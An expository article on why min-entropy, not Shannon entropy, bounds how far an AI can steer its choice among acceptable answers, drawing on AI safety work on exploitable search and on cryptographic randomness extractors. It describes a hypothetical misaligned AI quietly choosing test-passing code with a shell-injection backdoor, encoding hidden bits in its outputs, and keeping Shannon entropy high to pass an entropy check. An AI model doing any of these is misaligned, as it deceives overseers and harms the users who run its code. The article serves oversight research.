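# Min-entropy versus Shannon entropy as a limit on how an AI steers its choice of answers

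## The problem: an AI that can choose among many acceptable answers

Shannon entropy and min-entropy both measure how unpredictable a random choice is. Shannon entropy is an average over all the possible outcomes, while min-entropy depends only on the most likely one. These measures are useful in AI safety research because many tasks have very many acceptable answers, and an AI with its own aims could pick the answers that serve them. Requiring the AI to choose at random limits how much it can do this, but the size of the limit depends on which entropy the requirement controls.

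An ordinary programming task can leave an AI free to choose among several answers. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six AI coding agents a Java application with one file missing and a 322-line specification for rewriting it. The file had to run the operating system's "mount" command, which attaches a disk or folder, on paths that the application had stored earlier. The specification said what the command should do but not how the program should launch it. Four agents, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, passed the paths to the command as separate items in a list. The other two combined the command and paths into one line of text and passed it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. All six versions passed the same 12 functional tests, but in the two that use a shell, anyone who can store a path can include a semicolon followed by their own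 command, and the server will run it.

Nothing suggests that those two agents meant harm. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues audited 120 failed attempts and traced the flaws to habits. One model left out whatever the specification did not spell out, and another often reproduced published code from memory, including its vulnerability. But an AI that wanted a way back into the servers that would run its code could write the shell version and pass all 12 tests. To a user who accepts code once the tests pass, that version would look as good as the safe one.

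The choice between a list and a shell is only one of many. Writing a 150-line file involves decisions about names, the order of steps, helper functions, comments and spacing, most of which don't affect any test result. Forty independent two-way decisions give 2^40 versions of the file, about a trillion.

### The exploitable search problem

Pfau and Irving (2025) named this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The AI receives a task x and returns an output y. The overseer can compute a reward R(x, y) between 0 and 1, which covers everything the overseer can check. Tasks come from some distribution, so each AI has an average reward over them. Finding the best output is usually infeasible, so the AI is compared with an agent A* whose average reward is near the best achievable.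 The misaligned AI also has a secret reward function S, and it makes S as high as it can while keeping its average R within a small margin ε of what A* achieves.

In the mount example, R is the result of the functional tests, and S could be 1 for the shell version and 0 for the list version. For simplicity, we treat R as pass or fail. The acceptable answers to a task are then the outputs that score well enough on everything the overseer can check, and N is the number of them. Steering means choosing among them to serve a purpose the overseer did not set.

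The problem is most pressing in what AI safety researchers call low-stakes settings, where no single bad output is a catastrophe and an overseer can tolerate a few. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that training AI systems to argue against each other before a judge can cap the share of misaligned outputs in such settings, provided the model does not deliberately underperform during training. Pfau and Irving point out that such guarantees can leave a gap. If the reward is compatible with many solutions, an AI can answer correctly every time and still work towards a goal across hundreds of tasks, for instance by leaving small openings in different parts of a system that it can exploit later.

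People disagree about which cases belong here. The post's example is an AI that gives sound advice about which experiments to run but systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this is ordinary underperformance, because advice that mentions the oversight is better, and an overseer who can recognise the point when shown it would score that advice higher in a side-by-side comparison. Greenblatt's central case is an answer that does well on everything anyone can check but also carries a subtle vulnerability or spoils an experiment. The reply in defence of the post was that some flaws are easy for a model to produce and very hard to explain to a human, and that a plan spread over many steps may be invisible to a judge who sees one step at a time. Both sides can be right about their own cases, because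 the set of acceptable answers depends on the overseer as much as on the task and gets smaller as the overseer gets better.

Pfau and Irving give the AI's goal in two forms. The first is the one above, a high score on S. In the second, the AI holds extra bits z, unrelated to the task, and wants the output to carry them to a later reader, perhaps another copy of itself. The measure for this second goal is Shannon's channel capacity, the largest number of bits per answer that a reader of y could reliably recover. An AI that can choose freely among 1,024 (2^10) acceptable programs can send ten bits with each one. AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a list of open research problems, includes the general question of whether theory can bound what a model can hide in natural language.

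The first form matters more for alignment, but it refers to S, which only the AI knows. The second form does not refer to S, and Pfau and Irving argue that blocking it roughly blocks the first too. An AI that is free to serve either of two hidden goals, with different answers for each, can send one bit by picking which goal to serve, so an AI that cannot send a bit cannot make that choice. This argument works only if the AI is *unable* to send anything. That an AI happens to send nothing proves little, because one that always writes the shell version transmits zero bits and still does all of the harm.

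The natural remedy for both forms is to pick among the acceptable answers uniformly at random, so that each is equally likely. Suppose a task has 1,000 acceptable answers and one of them contains a backdoor, a hidden way in. A uniform draw delivers the backdoor one time in 1,000, whereas an AI that steers toward it delivers it with certainty. Under a uniform draw, the expected hidden score is the average of S over the acceptable answers. This holds for every S, so the overseer does not need to guess which S the AI is steering by. A uniform draw made without reference to z also carries no information about z. The overseer gives up little or no reward, since every answer in the draw is acceptable.

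This is hard to do in practice. Pfau and Irving estimate that a practical task might involve thousands of bits of free choice or more, and nobody can list 2^1000 programs and pick one at random. They propose a training game between two models to push an AI towards random choice. AISI has since listed the underlying question among its open problems, and its *Computational Complexity Theory* raises the possibility of proving that a system makes no "use" of its free parameters, meaning that it picks arbitrarily among equally good options. Without such a proof, a real AI's choices will be random to some degree, and a safety rule needs a number for that degree.

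### Two ways to measure the randomness

A probability distribution over the acceptable answers gives each answer y a probability p(y), and the probabilities add up to 1. Taking log2(1/p) converts a probability p into bits, which count how many times you have to halve 1 to reach p. An answer with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. This value is often called surprise because it is large for rare answers and zero for an answer that is certain.

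Shannon entropy is the average surprise, with each answer weighted by its probability:

H = Σ p(y) · log2(1/p(y))

Min-entropy is the surprise of the single most likely answer:

H_min = log2(1/p_max), where p_max is the largest of the p(y)

Take a task with four acceptable answers, which an AI gives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

| Answer | Probability | Surprise in bits | Probability × surprise |
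|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |

The last column adds up to a Shannon entropy of 1.75 bits. The min-entropy is 1 bit, the surprise of answer A. If the AI divided the other half of the probability differently among B, C and D, the Shannon entropy would change but the min-entropy would still be 1 bit.

Min-entropy directly limits the risk that someone guesses the AI's answer. If H_min is b bits, no answer has a probability above 2^−b, so a single guess succeeds with probability at most 2^−b. Shannon entropy instead gives, to within one question, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the answer under the best questioning scheme. Here, asking "Is it A? If not, is it B? If not, is it C?" takes exactly 1.75 questions on average.

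H_min can never exceed H, because min-entropy is the smallest of the surprises and Shannon entropy is their weighted average. The two are equal only when every answer the AI ever gives has the same probability. If the AI chooses uniformly among all N acceptable answers, each has a surprise of log2 N, so both entropies equal log2 N, which is 2 bits for the four answers above. This is the maximum for both. The logarithm is concave, so H, the average of log2(1/p), is at most the logarithm of the average of 1/p. That average is Σ p · (1/p), which equals the number of answers the AI ever gives and is therefore at most N. It follows that H_min ≤ H ≤ log2 N.

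An entropy figure is hard to interpret without N, the number of acceptable answers. Ten bits means a uniformly random choice if a task has 1,024 acceptable answers, but if it has 2^1000, ten bits could mean that the AI only ever gives 1,024 of them. It is therefore more useful to report the entropy deficiency, the number of bits by which an entropy falls short of log2 N. In the four-answer example, the Shannon deficiency is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 bits and the min-entropy deficiency is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The min-entropy deficiency is always at least as large as the Shannon deficiency, because min-entropy never exceeds Shannon entropy. If the min-entropy deficiency is d bits, the most likely answer has probability 2^d/N, which is 2^d times its probability under uniform choice. In the example d = 1, so answer A comes up twice as often as it would under uniform choice. The Shannon deficiency of 0.25 bits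 makes the same distribution look much closer to uniform.

### What randomising cannot do

Even a deficiency of zero does not make the answers safe. If a fraction f of the acceptable answers do the harm in question, a uniform choice picks one of them with probability f. More randomness cannot lower that probability, because a uniform choice is already as random as possible.

The share can be large. On the 450 tasks that Wu and colleagues set, only 18% to 28% of each model's test-passing answers were also secure, so roughly three in four contained an exploitable flaw. These figures describe what six models write, not a uniform draw from all the programs that would pass. The tasks also come from software with known vulnerabilities, and everyday code may well be more secure. Still, the figures show how little a functional test can reveal about f. For some kinds of flaw, such as returning data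 that the program should withhold, almost none of the passing answers were secure.

Uniform choice lowers a malicious AI's probability of harm from 1 to f, but it also raises the probability to f for an AI that would always have written the safe version. Pfau and Irving aim for what they call a weak goal, a probability of ½ for a bad output, and they reach it by assuming that every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar visible reward. A bad output might be a good program plus a subtle flaw that someone could cut out. But to reach ½, each bad output needs its own good partner. A sound program with a hundred places to insert a flaw has a hundred bad neighbours, and all of them may share the same repaired version, in which case about 99% of that group is bad. Greenblatt objected that even ½ is too high, and that there was no visible route from incentives that produce harm half the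 time to incentives that almost never do. The reply was that with ideal sampling nearly all outputs should be good, so ½ understates what the method could achieve. This amounts to claiming that f is close to 0, which will be true for some tasks and false for others.

Random choice can still help when f is not small, because it makes flaws hard to coordinate. Suppose an attack needs matching flaws in three components that the AI writes on separate occasions, and 1 in 100 acceptable versions of each component has the right flaw. An AI that can steer its choices can produce all three flaws at will. If each version is instead drawn independently and uniformly at random, the chance of getting all three is one in a million. Outside attackers can still find other flaws that appear at random, but those flaws do not enable the attack the AI planned.

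Lowering f itself requires other methods. Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with an added sentence asking for secure code, and the share of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answers that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Such a reminder helps when a model's flaws are accidental, but an AI that inserts flaws deliberately can ignore it. To guard against such an AI, the overseer has to run more checks, so that harmful answers no longer count as acceptable. Claude Fable 5's answers passed the functional tests on 410 tasks, and an overseer who had also run the security tests would have rejected 297 of them.

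## How Shannon entropy can stay high while one answer is likely

Suppose that exactly one of the N acceptable answers to a task contains a backdoor, and an AI is trying to give that answer with probability p while looking as random as possible. Its best plan is to pick uniformly at random from the other N − 1 answers the rest of the time.

The backdoored answer then has a surprise of log2(1/p). Each of the others has probability (1 − p)/(N − 1), so its surprise is log2(1/(1 − p)) + log2(N − 1). The Shannon entropy, the average of these surprises, is therefore:

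H = h(p) + (1 − p) · log2(N − 1)

where h(p) = p · log2(1/p) + (1 − p) · log2(1/(1 − p))

The first term, h(p), is the entropy of the coin, which is at most 1 bit. The second is the entropy of the uniform draw multiplied by the probability that the AI makes that draw. The min-entropy is log2(1/p), as long as p is at least 1/N.

A program that leaves 100 independent two-way decisions open has N = 2^100 acceptable versions, and both entropies have a maximum of 100 bits.

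| Probability of the backdoored answer | Shannon entropy (bits) | Shannon deficiency (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.1 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 90.5 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 1.0 |

In the middle row, the AI delivers the backdoor on one task in ten, whereas a uniform draw would deliver it with probability 2^−100. Yet the Shannon entropy is above 90% of its maximum.

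In that row, every answer would have a surprise of 100 bits under uniform choice. Raising the backdoored answer's probability to 0.1 makes it 10^29 times as likely and cuts its surprise to 3.3 bits, but it has a weight of only 0.1 in the average, so the average falls by only 9.7 bits. The other answers become slightly rarer, and their surprise rises to 100.15 bits, which adds back a little over 0.1 bits. The Shannon entropy therefore drops by about one bit for each percentage point of p.

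Having more acceptable answers does not make Shannon entropy an effective limit on steering. If an AI gives one chosen answer with probability p and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other N − 1 answers, the ratio of its Shannon entropy H to the maximum, log2 N, approaches 1 − p as N grows. An AI can therefore keep 99% of the maximum Shannon entropy and still give the chosen answer about 1% of the time.

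The AI can also raise its Shannon entropy without becoming safer. If it delivers the backdoor one time in ten and otherwise picks from 2^50 safe programs, its Shannon entropy is 45.5 bits. Widening that pool to all the other acceptable programs raises this to 90.5 bits, but the backdoor is just as likely as before, so the min-entropy stays at 3.3 bits. *Unexploitable search* warns of a similar effect in training methods that reward entropy, since a model can earn the reward by choosing its variable names more randomly.

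### Turning a limit on one answer into an entropy floor

An overseer would normally start by setting a limit on how likely any single answer may be. A limit of one in a million means a min-entropy of at least log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, whatever the value of N.

To find the equivalent floor for Shannon entropy, the overseer needs to know how high H can go when some answer has probability p. The coin-flip plan gives the maximum. Any distribution amounts to a coin flip that decides whether the AI gives that answer, followed, if it doesn't, by a choice among the other N − 1. The flip contributes h(p), and the second choice happens with probability 1 − p and has entropy of at most log2(N − 1), so H is at most h(p) + (1 − p) log2(N − 1). Sakai and Iwata (2016) point out in *Sharp Bounds Between Two Rényi Entropies of Distinct Positive Orders* that this bound is a version of Fano's inequality,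 which relates entropy to the chance of guessing wrongly.

The formula for H decreases as p rises above 1/N. A Shannon entropy above its value at p = 0.000001 therefore guarantees that no answer is as likely as one in a million, and any lower floor would let through an AI that breaks the limit. For N = 2^100 that value is 99.99992 bits, so the rule has to demand a Shannon entropy within about 0.00008 bits of the maximum. When p is small but still far above 1/N, the permitted deficiency is approximately

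p · (log2 N − log2(1/p) − 1.44)

With 1,000 bits of free choice instead of 100, the allowance grows to about 0.001 bits. In both cases, the allowance is roughly one millionth of the maximum, the same fraction as the limit.

A rule this strict would protect against the backdoor, but it would also reject AIs that don't pose that risk. For example, an AI might make 99 of its 100 decisions with a fair coin and, on the last one, indent with spaces 51% of the time and tabs 49%. Its most likely program has a probability below 2^−99, but the slight preference for spaces lowers the Shannon entropy by 0.0003 bits, more than three times the reduction the rule allows.

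Loosening the rule brings back the original problem. An AI that always uses spaces and chooses everything else at random has a Shannon entropy of exactly 99 bits, and it produces no program with probability above 2^−99. An AI that follows the coin-flip plan and delivers the backdoor on about one task in 92 also has a Shannon entropy of 99 bits. No threshold on Shannon entropy can accept the first AI and reject the second. A min-entropy floor of 20 bits can, because their min-entropies are 99 and 6.5 bits respectively.

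The min-entropy guaranteed by a small Shannon deficiency grows very slowly as tasks get bigger. When the free choice amounts to n bits, a deficiency of one bit allows a single answer to have a probability slightly above 1/n, so the guaranteed min-entropy is only about log2 n. For a task with 1,000 bits of free choice, a Shannon entropy of 999 bits guarantees a min-entropy of about 10 bits.

### Collision entropy and Skórski's bound

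Cryptographers face the same question about secret keys, which have to be hard to guess. Much of their work on it uses a third measure, collision entropy. If p(y) is the probability of answer y, two independent draws agree with probability Σ p(y)², and the collision entropy is the negative logarithm of that chance:

H2 = −log2 Σ p(y)²

In the earlier example, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, two draws agree with probability 11/32, so the collision entropy is 1.54 bits. It always lies between the min-entropy, which is 1 bit here, and the Shannon entropy, which is 1.75 bits. It is also never more than twice the min-entropy, because two draws are at least as likely to agree as they are to both give the most likely answer. A low collision entropy therefore means a low min-entropy, and the min-entropy is always at least half the collision entropy.

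Skórski (2015), in *Shannon Entropy Versus Renyi Entropy from a Cryptographic Viewpoint*, worked out exactly how low the collision entropy can be at a given Shannon entropy. The worst case is again the coin-flip plan, with one likely value and all the others equal. Skórski's proof first shows that the worst distribution can contain at most two different probabilities. It then shows that only one value can have the larger of the two. If two values shared it, moving a little probability from one to the other, with a tiny adjustment elsewhere to keep the Shannon entropy fixed, would make a collision more likely. If b is the probability of the likely value, the minimum is

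H2 = −log2(b² + (1 − b)²/(N − 1))

and the formula for H given earlier, with b in place of p, determines b. Sakai and Iwata extended the result in *Extremal Relations Between Shannon Entropy and ℓα-Norm* (2016), where the same shape turns out to be extreme for a whole family of entropies that includes collision entropy.

In a later paper, *Entropy of Independent Experiments, Revisited* (2017), Skórski calculated the bound for a string of 256 bits, a common length for a key. Such a string can have 255.999 bits of Shannon entropy but only 35.7 bits of collision entropy. In that worst case, one particular key comes up about once in 237,000 draws, so the min-entropy is just under 18 bits. Skórski describes the approach to full collision entropy as "extremely slow".

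Skórski's 2015 paper applies the bound to tests of uniformity. Some of the statistical tests that engineers use to check random number generators, such as Ueli Maurer's universal test from 1992, in effect estimate Shannon entropy. If a test estimates the Shannon entropy of an n-bit source at n − ε, with ε small, the bound still allows one string to have a probability slightly above ε/n. That probability is negligible for many purposes but far too high for a cryptographic key. To rule out any 256-bit string with a probability above 2^−80, a test would have to establish that ε is below about 2^−73 bits. Skórski concludes that Shannon entropy is a poor guide to the quality of randomness for cryptography, except in very special settings.

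Collision entropy falls much further than Shannon entropy when one answer is too likely. If one of 2^100 answers has a probability of one in a million and the rest are equally likely, the Shannon entropy is only 0.00008 bits below its maximum of 100 bits, while the collision entropy drops from 100 bits to 40. Counting how often pairs of draws agree can therefore test uniformity. According to *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020), the number of draws this test needs grows with the square root of N, the number of possible answers. For N = 2^100, that is on the order of 2^50 draws, and estimating min-entropy for a real model is no easier.

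Shannon entropy is informative in some special settings, such as when bits are independent. Skórski cites German guidelines under which a generator's output should have more than 0.997 bits of Shannon entropy per bit and no dependencies between bits. If dependencies were allowed, a 128-bit key could average 0.997 bits of Shannon entropy per bit and still take one particular value about once in 308 draws. If the bits are independent and each has 0.997 bits of Shannon entropy, the more likely value of each bit has a probability of about 0.53, so the most likely key has a probability of about 2^−116.

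### Passwords written by language models

The coin-flip plan is a worst case, but a real language model has come close to that distribution on a simple task. In *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), the cybersecurity company Irregular asked several models to generate a password. With 70 usable characters, there are about 2^98 possible 16-character passwords, and a person comparing two of them has little reason to prefer one. The password manager KeePass rated a password by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at around 100 bits.

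Irregular gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same one-line request 50 times, each time in a new conversation. One 16-character string came up 18 times. The other 32 runs produced 29 different strings, three of which appeared twice. Nothing suggests that Claude was steering towards a hidden purpose, but the distribution has the dangerous shape, with one very likely answer and a long tail of rare ones.

The string appeared in 18 of 50 runs (36%), which gives a min-entropy of log2(50/18), or about 1.5 bits. With only 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the string's probability is about 24% to 50%, so the min-entropy is probably between 1 and 2 bits. A more cautious method from NIST, the US standards agency, adds 2.576 standard errors to the observed frequency before taking the logarithm, and gives 0.9 bits.

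These runs used a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model picks its less likely options. At a temperature of 0, the favourite string came up in all ten of Irregular's runs, so every kind of entropy measured on them is zero. At 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows, it came up in two of ten runs, but ten runs are too few to show whether the higher temperature helped.

Irregular's own estimate for Claude was far higher, at 27 bits. It calculated the Shannon entropy of the character at each position across all 50 passwords and added up the results. The first character, for example, was a capital G in just over half of the passwords and had a Shannon entropy of 2.08 bits. Irregular presented the total as a sign of weakness, since 16 truly random characters would have 98 bits. Even so, 27 bits suggests that an attacker would have to try about 130 million passwords, but an attacker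 who knew the password Claude gave most often would succeed on the first attempt about a third of the time.

Most of the difference between 27 bits and 1.5 bits comes from adding up the positions separately, and only a small part from using Shannon entropy. Adding them up assumes that each character is chosen independently, but the first few characters largely determine the rest. If a model writes only two passwords, each half the time, and they differ in all 16 positions, then each position has 1 bit of Shannon entropy and the sum is 16 bits. The whole password has only 1 bit of entropy, because the model is choosing between two equally likely options.

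Treating each of the 50 passwords as one whole answer avoids this error.

| Measure for Claude Opus 4.6's passwords | Bits |
|---|---|
| 16 truly random characters, for comparison | 98 |
| Shannon entropies of the separate positions, added up | 27 |
| Shannon entropy of whole passwords | 4.0 |
| Collision entropy of whole passwords | 3.0 |
| Min-entropy of whole passwords | 1.5 |

The collision figure comes from counting the pairs of runs that produced the same password, which were 156 of the 1,225 possible pairs. The Shannon figure of 4.0 bits is probably too low, because an estimate from 50 runs cannot exceed log2 50, or 5.6 bits, however varied the model's output is. More than half of the runs gave a string that appeared only once, so many other strings must have gone unseen. A standard correction for unseen strings raises the estimate to about 5.3 bits. With either Shannon estimate, the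 treatment of characters accounts for 85% to 90% of the gap, and the difference between an average and a worst case accounts for the remaining 2.5 to 4 bits.

Irregular's lowest Shannon-based estimate, 20 bits, is for a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and uses a better method. GPT-5.2 can report the probabilities of its five most likely options at each step. Irregular used these to calculate the entropy of each character in one 20-character password. The probabilities already depend on the earlier characters, so adding the entropies avoids the error in the Claude estimate. Averaged over many responses, this sum would equal the Shannon entropy of the whole password, but a single response gives only a rough estimate.

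Even this sounder figure is an average. Irregular also printed 50 passwords from separate GPT-5.2 runs, and one of them appears twice. If the model chose evenly among 2^20 passwords, only about one in 850 sets of 50 would contain a repeat. One repeat is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of GPT-5.2's passwords are much likelier than 20 bits would imply.

Models also make up passwords in programming work, where perhaps nobody will look at them. Irregular found that coding agents setting up a database sometimes write a made-up password into a configuration file, even though the developer didn't ask for one. When Irregular asked Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, to "generate" a password, it usually called a proper random number generator, but when asked to "suggest" one, it made up the password itself.

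## Why cryptography measures imperfect randomness by min-entropy

A cryptographic key should be as hard to guess as a run of fair coin tosses. Computers have no fair coins, so they gather unpredictable data from their surroundings. Shaltiel's *An introduction to randomness extractors* gives the examples of radioactive noise, how long a disk operation takes and the timing of a user's keystrokes. Such data contain some randomness, but some values are more likely than others, and earlier bits can help predict later ones. Nobody knows the exact probabilities, because they shift as the computer's environment changes.

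To get a key, a system feeds the data to a randomness extractor, a function that turns a long, imperfectly random input into a shorter, nearly uniform output. The source is whatever produces the input. A cryptographer has to decide what to require of the source and assume the worst about everything else. An overseer is in much the same position with an AI when nobody can write down its distribution over acceptable answers.

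### What a source must guarantee

The mathematician John von Neumann described an early extractor in 1951, for a coin with an unknown bias. You toss the coin in pairs, discard each pair that matches, and keep the first toss of each remaining pair. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the toss you keep is equally likely to be heads or tails. The method requires independent tosses with a constant bias, but physical noise may not meet either condition.

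In 1986 Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani dropped the requirement that the bits be independent. They assumed only that each bit is a little unpredictable to someone who has seen all the earlier ones, and they proved that no single function can turn every such source into even one nearly fair bit.

Chor and Goldreich assumed even less about their sources in *Unbiased Bits From Sources of Weak Randomness and Probabilistic Communication Complexity* (1984, journal version 1988). They required only distributions in which "no single string is too probable". This limits the probability of the most likely outcome, and Goldreich noted in 2006 that researchers now call it the min-entropy model. According to Luca Trevisan's short history, David Zuckerman introduced the current definition in 1990, and Zuckerman and Noam Nisan coined the word "extractor" in 1993. Their journal article, *Randomness is Linear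 in Space*, followed in 1996. According to *Nearly-Linear Time Seeded Extractors with Short Seeds* (2024), min-entropy has been the most common measure of a weak source since Chor and Goldreich's work.

Every extractor needs a guarantee of this kind. If a function outputs m perfectly uniform bits, each possible output has probability 2^−m. An input with a higher probability would make its output too likely, so no input can have a probability above 2^−m. The source must therefore have at least m bits of min-entropy. Shaltiel adds that an extractor with a small error needs a source that is close to one with m bits of min-entropy.

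Bun (2022) points out in *More on extractors, Nisan's PRG* that every source with k bits of min-entropy is a mixture of uniform distributions, each over a set of 2^k strings. An extractor that works for all such uniform distributions therefore works for every source with k bits of min-entropy, however irregular its probabilities are.

### Why no single function works for every source

High min-entropy is necessary but not enough. Any function that gives a yes or a no for each of the 2^n strings of n bits must give the same result for at least half of them, or 2^(n−1). A source that draws uniformly from those strings has at least n − 1 bits of min-entropy, at most one short of the maximum, yet the function gives the same result every time.

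Suppose the function checks whether a 256-bit string has an even number of ones. It returns the same answer for every string from a source that draws uniformly from the 2^255 strings with an even number of ones. That source's min-entropy and Shannon entropy are both 255 bits, so replacing one measure with the other would not help.

This argument chooses the function before the source. One way around it is to use two independent sources. Chor and Goldreich proved that suitable functions exist even if each source has only a little min-entropy, and they constructed some for sources whose min-entropy is at least half their length. The more common way is to select the function with a seed, a short random string that is in effect a second, perfectly uniform source.

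A seeded extractor takes an n-bit input x and a seed s and outputs m bits. For every source of x that has at least k bits of min-entropy and is independent of the seed, the output must be within statistical distance ε of uniform, even for an attacker who can see the seed. Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If ε is 2^−32, an attack that succeeds with probability p against a perfectly random key succeeds with probability at most p + 2^−32 against the extracted key, however much computing power the attacker has.

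The extractor's seed must be random, but it can be public and reused as long as the sources stay independent of it. The seed can also be short. Good extractors exist with seeds of about log2(n − k) + 2 log2(1/ε) bits, which is 71 bits plus a small constant for n = 256, k = 128 and ε = 2^−32.

### The leftover hash lemma

The best-known extractor uses longer seeds but is very simple. Suppose you want a 64-bit key from a 256-bit input that has at least 128 bits of min-entropy. For each of the 64 output bits, you choose a random subset of the input bits. The output bit is 0 if that subset contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. The seed is the list of 64 subsets, which takes 64 × 256 = 16,384 bits to write down.

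This is an example of universal hashing, which means that two different inputs rarely give the same output. Two different inputs differ in at least one position. For each output bit, a coin toss decides whether the random subset includes that position, which determines whether the two inputs give the same bit. They therefore agree on any one output bit with probability 1/2 and on all 64 with probability 2^−64.

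The leftover hash lemma says how close to uniform the output is. Its proof has two steps, and the first counts collisions. Draw two inputs independently from the source and hash both with the same seed. The outputs can agree in two ways:

- The two inputs are the same. The probability of this is Σ p(x)², which is at most the largest p(x), and so at most 2^−k.
- The inputs differ but the hash gives the same output for both. For an m-bit output this adds at most 2^−m.

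The outputs therefore match with probability at most 2^−m + 2^−k. Two uniform outputs would match with probability 2^−m, so the excess is at most 2^−k. In the example, the uniform probability is 2^−64 and the excess is at most 2^−128.

In the second step, a small excess of collisions limits the distance from uniform. For a given seed, write q(y) for the probability of output y. The sum of the squared differences, Σ (q(y) − 2^−m)², equals Σ q(y)² − 2^−m, which is exactly the excess. There are 2^m outputs, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of the plain differences, ignoring their signs, is at most the square root of 2^m times the sum of the squares. The statistical distance is half of that sum. Averaged over all seeds, it is at most

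½ · √(2^m · 2^−k) = ½ · 2^((m − k)/2)

With k = 128 and m = 64, the distance is at most 2^−33, or about one in 8.6 billion. In general, extracting m = k − 2 log2(1/ε) bits keeps the output within ε of uniform. For ε = 2^−32, this loses 64 bits of min-entropy, half of the source's 128. Jaikumar Radhakrishnan and Amnon Ta-Shma proved in 2000 that no extractor can reduce this loss by more than a small constant.

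The proof uses only the probability that two independent draws from the source are equal, so k bits of collision entropy are enough. A source with k bits of min-entropy always has at least that much. The lemma also holds when an attacker knows something related to the input, provided that k counts only the min-entropy that remains given what the attacker knows.

Some applications need only half as much extra min-entropy. In *Leftover Hash Lemma, Revisited*, Barak, Dodis and colleagues (2011) studied applications such as digital signatures, where an attacker wins by producing a forgery. The ordinary lemma has to cover every event, including those with a probability near 1/2. A successful forgery is very rare when the key is perfectly random, and an imperfect key can raise the probability of such a rare event by much less than it can for a likely one. If an attacker forges with probability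 ε against a perfect key, the probability is at most ε + √(ε · 2^(m − k)) against an m-bit key extracted from a source with min-entropy k.

The table applies both bounds to a source with 128 bits of min-entropy and a signature scheme with ε = 2^−32.

| Bits extracted | Distance from uniform, at most | Probability of forgery, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2^−33 | about 2^−32 |
| 96 | 2^−17 | 2^−31 |
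| 128 | 1/2 | about 2^−16 |

At 96 bits, the attacker's chance has only doubled. Even with no loss, the signature scheme keeps some protection, although the ordinary lemma then guarantees almost nothing.

### A key from 129 bits of Shannon entropy

Suppose a faulty generator outputs 256 zeros half the time and a uniformly random 256-bit string the rest of the time. This is the coin-flip plan from the backdoor example, with the string of zeros in place of the backdoored answer. Its Shannon entropy is 1 bit for the coin flip plus half of 256, or about 129 bits. An engineer who used 129 as k in the lemma would expect to extract 65 good bits.

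Half the time, however, the input is the string of zeros, and anyone who knows the seed can hash that string and guess the key at the first attempt. With the random subsets described above, the attacker doesn't even need the seed, because no subset of the zeros contains a one and the key is always all zeros. The first step of the lemma's proof fails here because the generator has only 1 bit of min-entropy. Two draws from it agree at least a quarter of the time, whereas two draws from a source with 129 bits of min-entropy would agree with probability at most 2^−129.

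A secret seed would not repair the source. A seed of d bits can turn the string of zeros into at most 2^d different keys, so any unpredictability in those keys comes from the seed. Trevisan and Roch (2005), in *Notes for Lecture 17*, use this fact with a more extreme source, which outputs a random string with probability 2^−100 and only zeros otherwise. Its Shannon entropy grows in proportion to its length, so a long enough string would meet any minimum, though reaching a Shannon entropy of 128 bits would take a string of about 2^107 bits. In practice nobody would ever see anything but zeros. Dodis, Ristenpart and Vadhan (2012), in *Randomness Condensers for Efficiently Samplable, Seed-Dependent Sources*, define extractors for sources with a given min-entropy or collision entropy, and remark that Shannon entropy cannot provide a meaningful guarantee.

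### Johnston's objection

Johnston (2019), who worked at the network equipment maker Juniper Networks, criticised NIST's standards for using min-entropy to assess raw noise. *Comments on Cryptographic Entropy Measurement* argues that they should use Shannon entropy instead.

Part of the objection is mathematical. Claude Shannon listed a few properties that a measure of uncertainty ought to have and proved that only the average surprise has them. Alfréd Rényi later loosened the requirement about averaging, so that you may transform each surprise with some function, take the average, and then reverse the transformation. This gives a family of measures that includes collision entropy. Min-entropy is the limit of this family, but it fails even the looser requirement because at the limit the function becomes a constant, which can't be reversed.

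Johnston also objects to min-entropy on practical grounds. The central limit theorem, which makes the error of an average predictable, does not apply to min-entropy, so confidence intervals are harder to justify. A device often combines several sources, and Johnston argues that improving one of them should raise the measured entropy but may leave the min-entropy unchanged. Johnston rejects the argument that min-entropy is the cautious choice, comparing it to a ruler that is always a centimetre too short, which nobody would use.

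A security bound does not need most of these properties. *Some Notions of Entropy for Cryptography* (Reyzin, 2011) presents min-entropy as a measure of how easily someone can guess a value in a single attempt. A cryptographer needs an upper limit on that chance, and the leftover hash lemma needs only a limit on the chance that two draws give the same value. Neither step of its proof averages surprises. The comparison with a ruler also fails, because the difference between the two entropies is not constant. They are equal for a uniform source but differ by 128 bits for the generator that outputs zeros half the time.

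Johnston's case for Shannon entropy rests partly on a claim that holds only when all the outputs a generator can produce are equally likely. Johnston writes that if each output contains k bits of Shannon entropy, an attacker can guess the next one with a probability of only 2^−k. The faulty generator's output has about 129 bits of Shannon entropy, but an attacker who guesses zeros is right half the time.

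The complaint about several sources can be true of a device that picks one of its sources at random each time. The most likely output may come from the worse source, and improving the better one then leaves the min-entropy unchanged. But if a device joins the outputs of independent sources, their min-entropies add up. If the most likely values of two sources have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the most likely joint output has a probability of 1/8, which gives 3 bits of min-entropy. Improving the second source from 1/4 to 1/8 raises the total to 4 bits.

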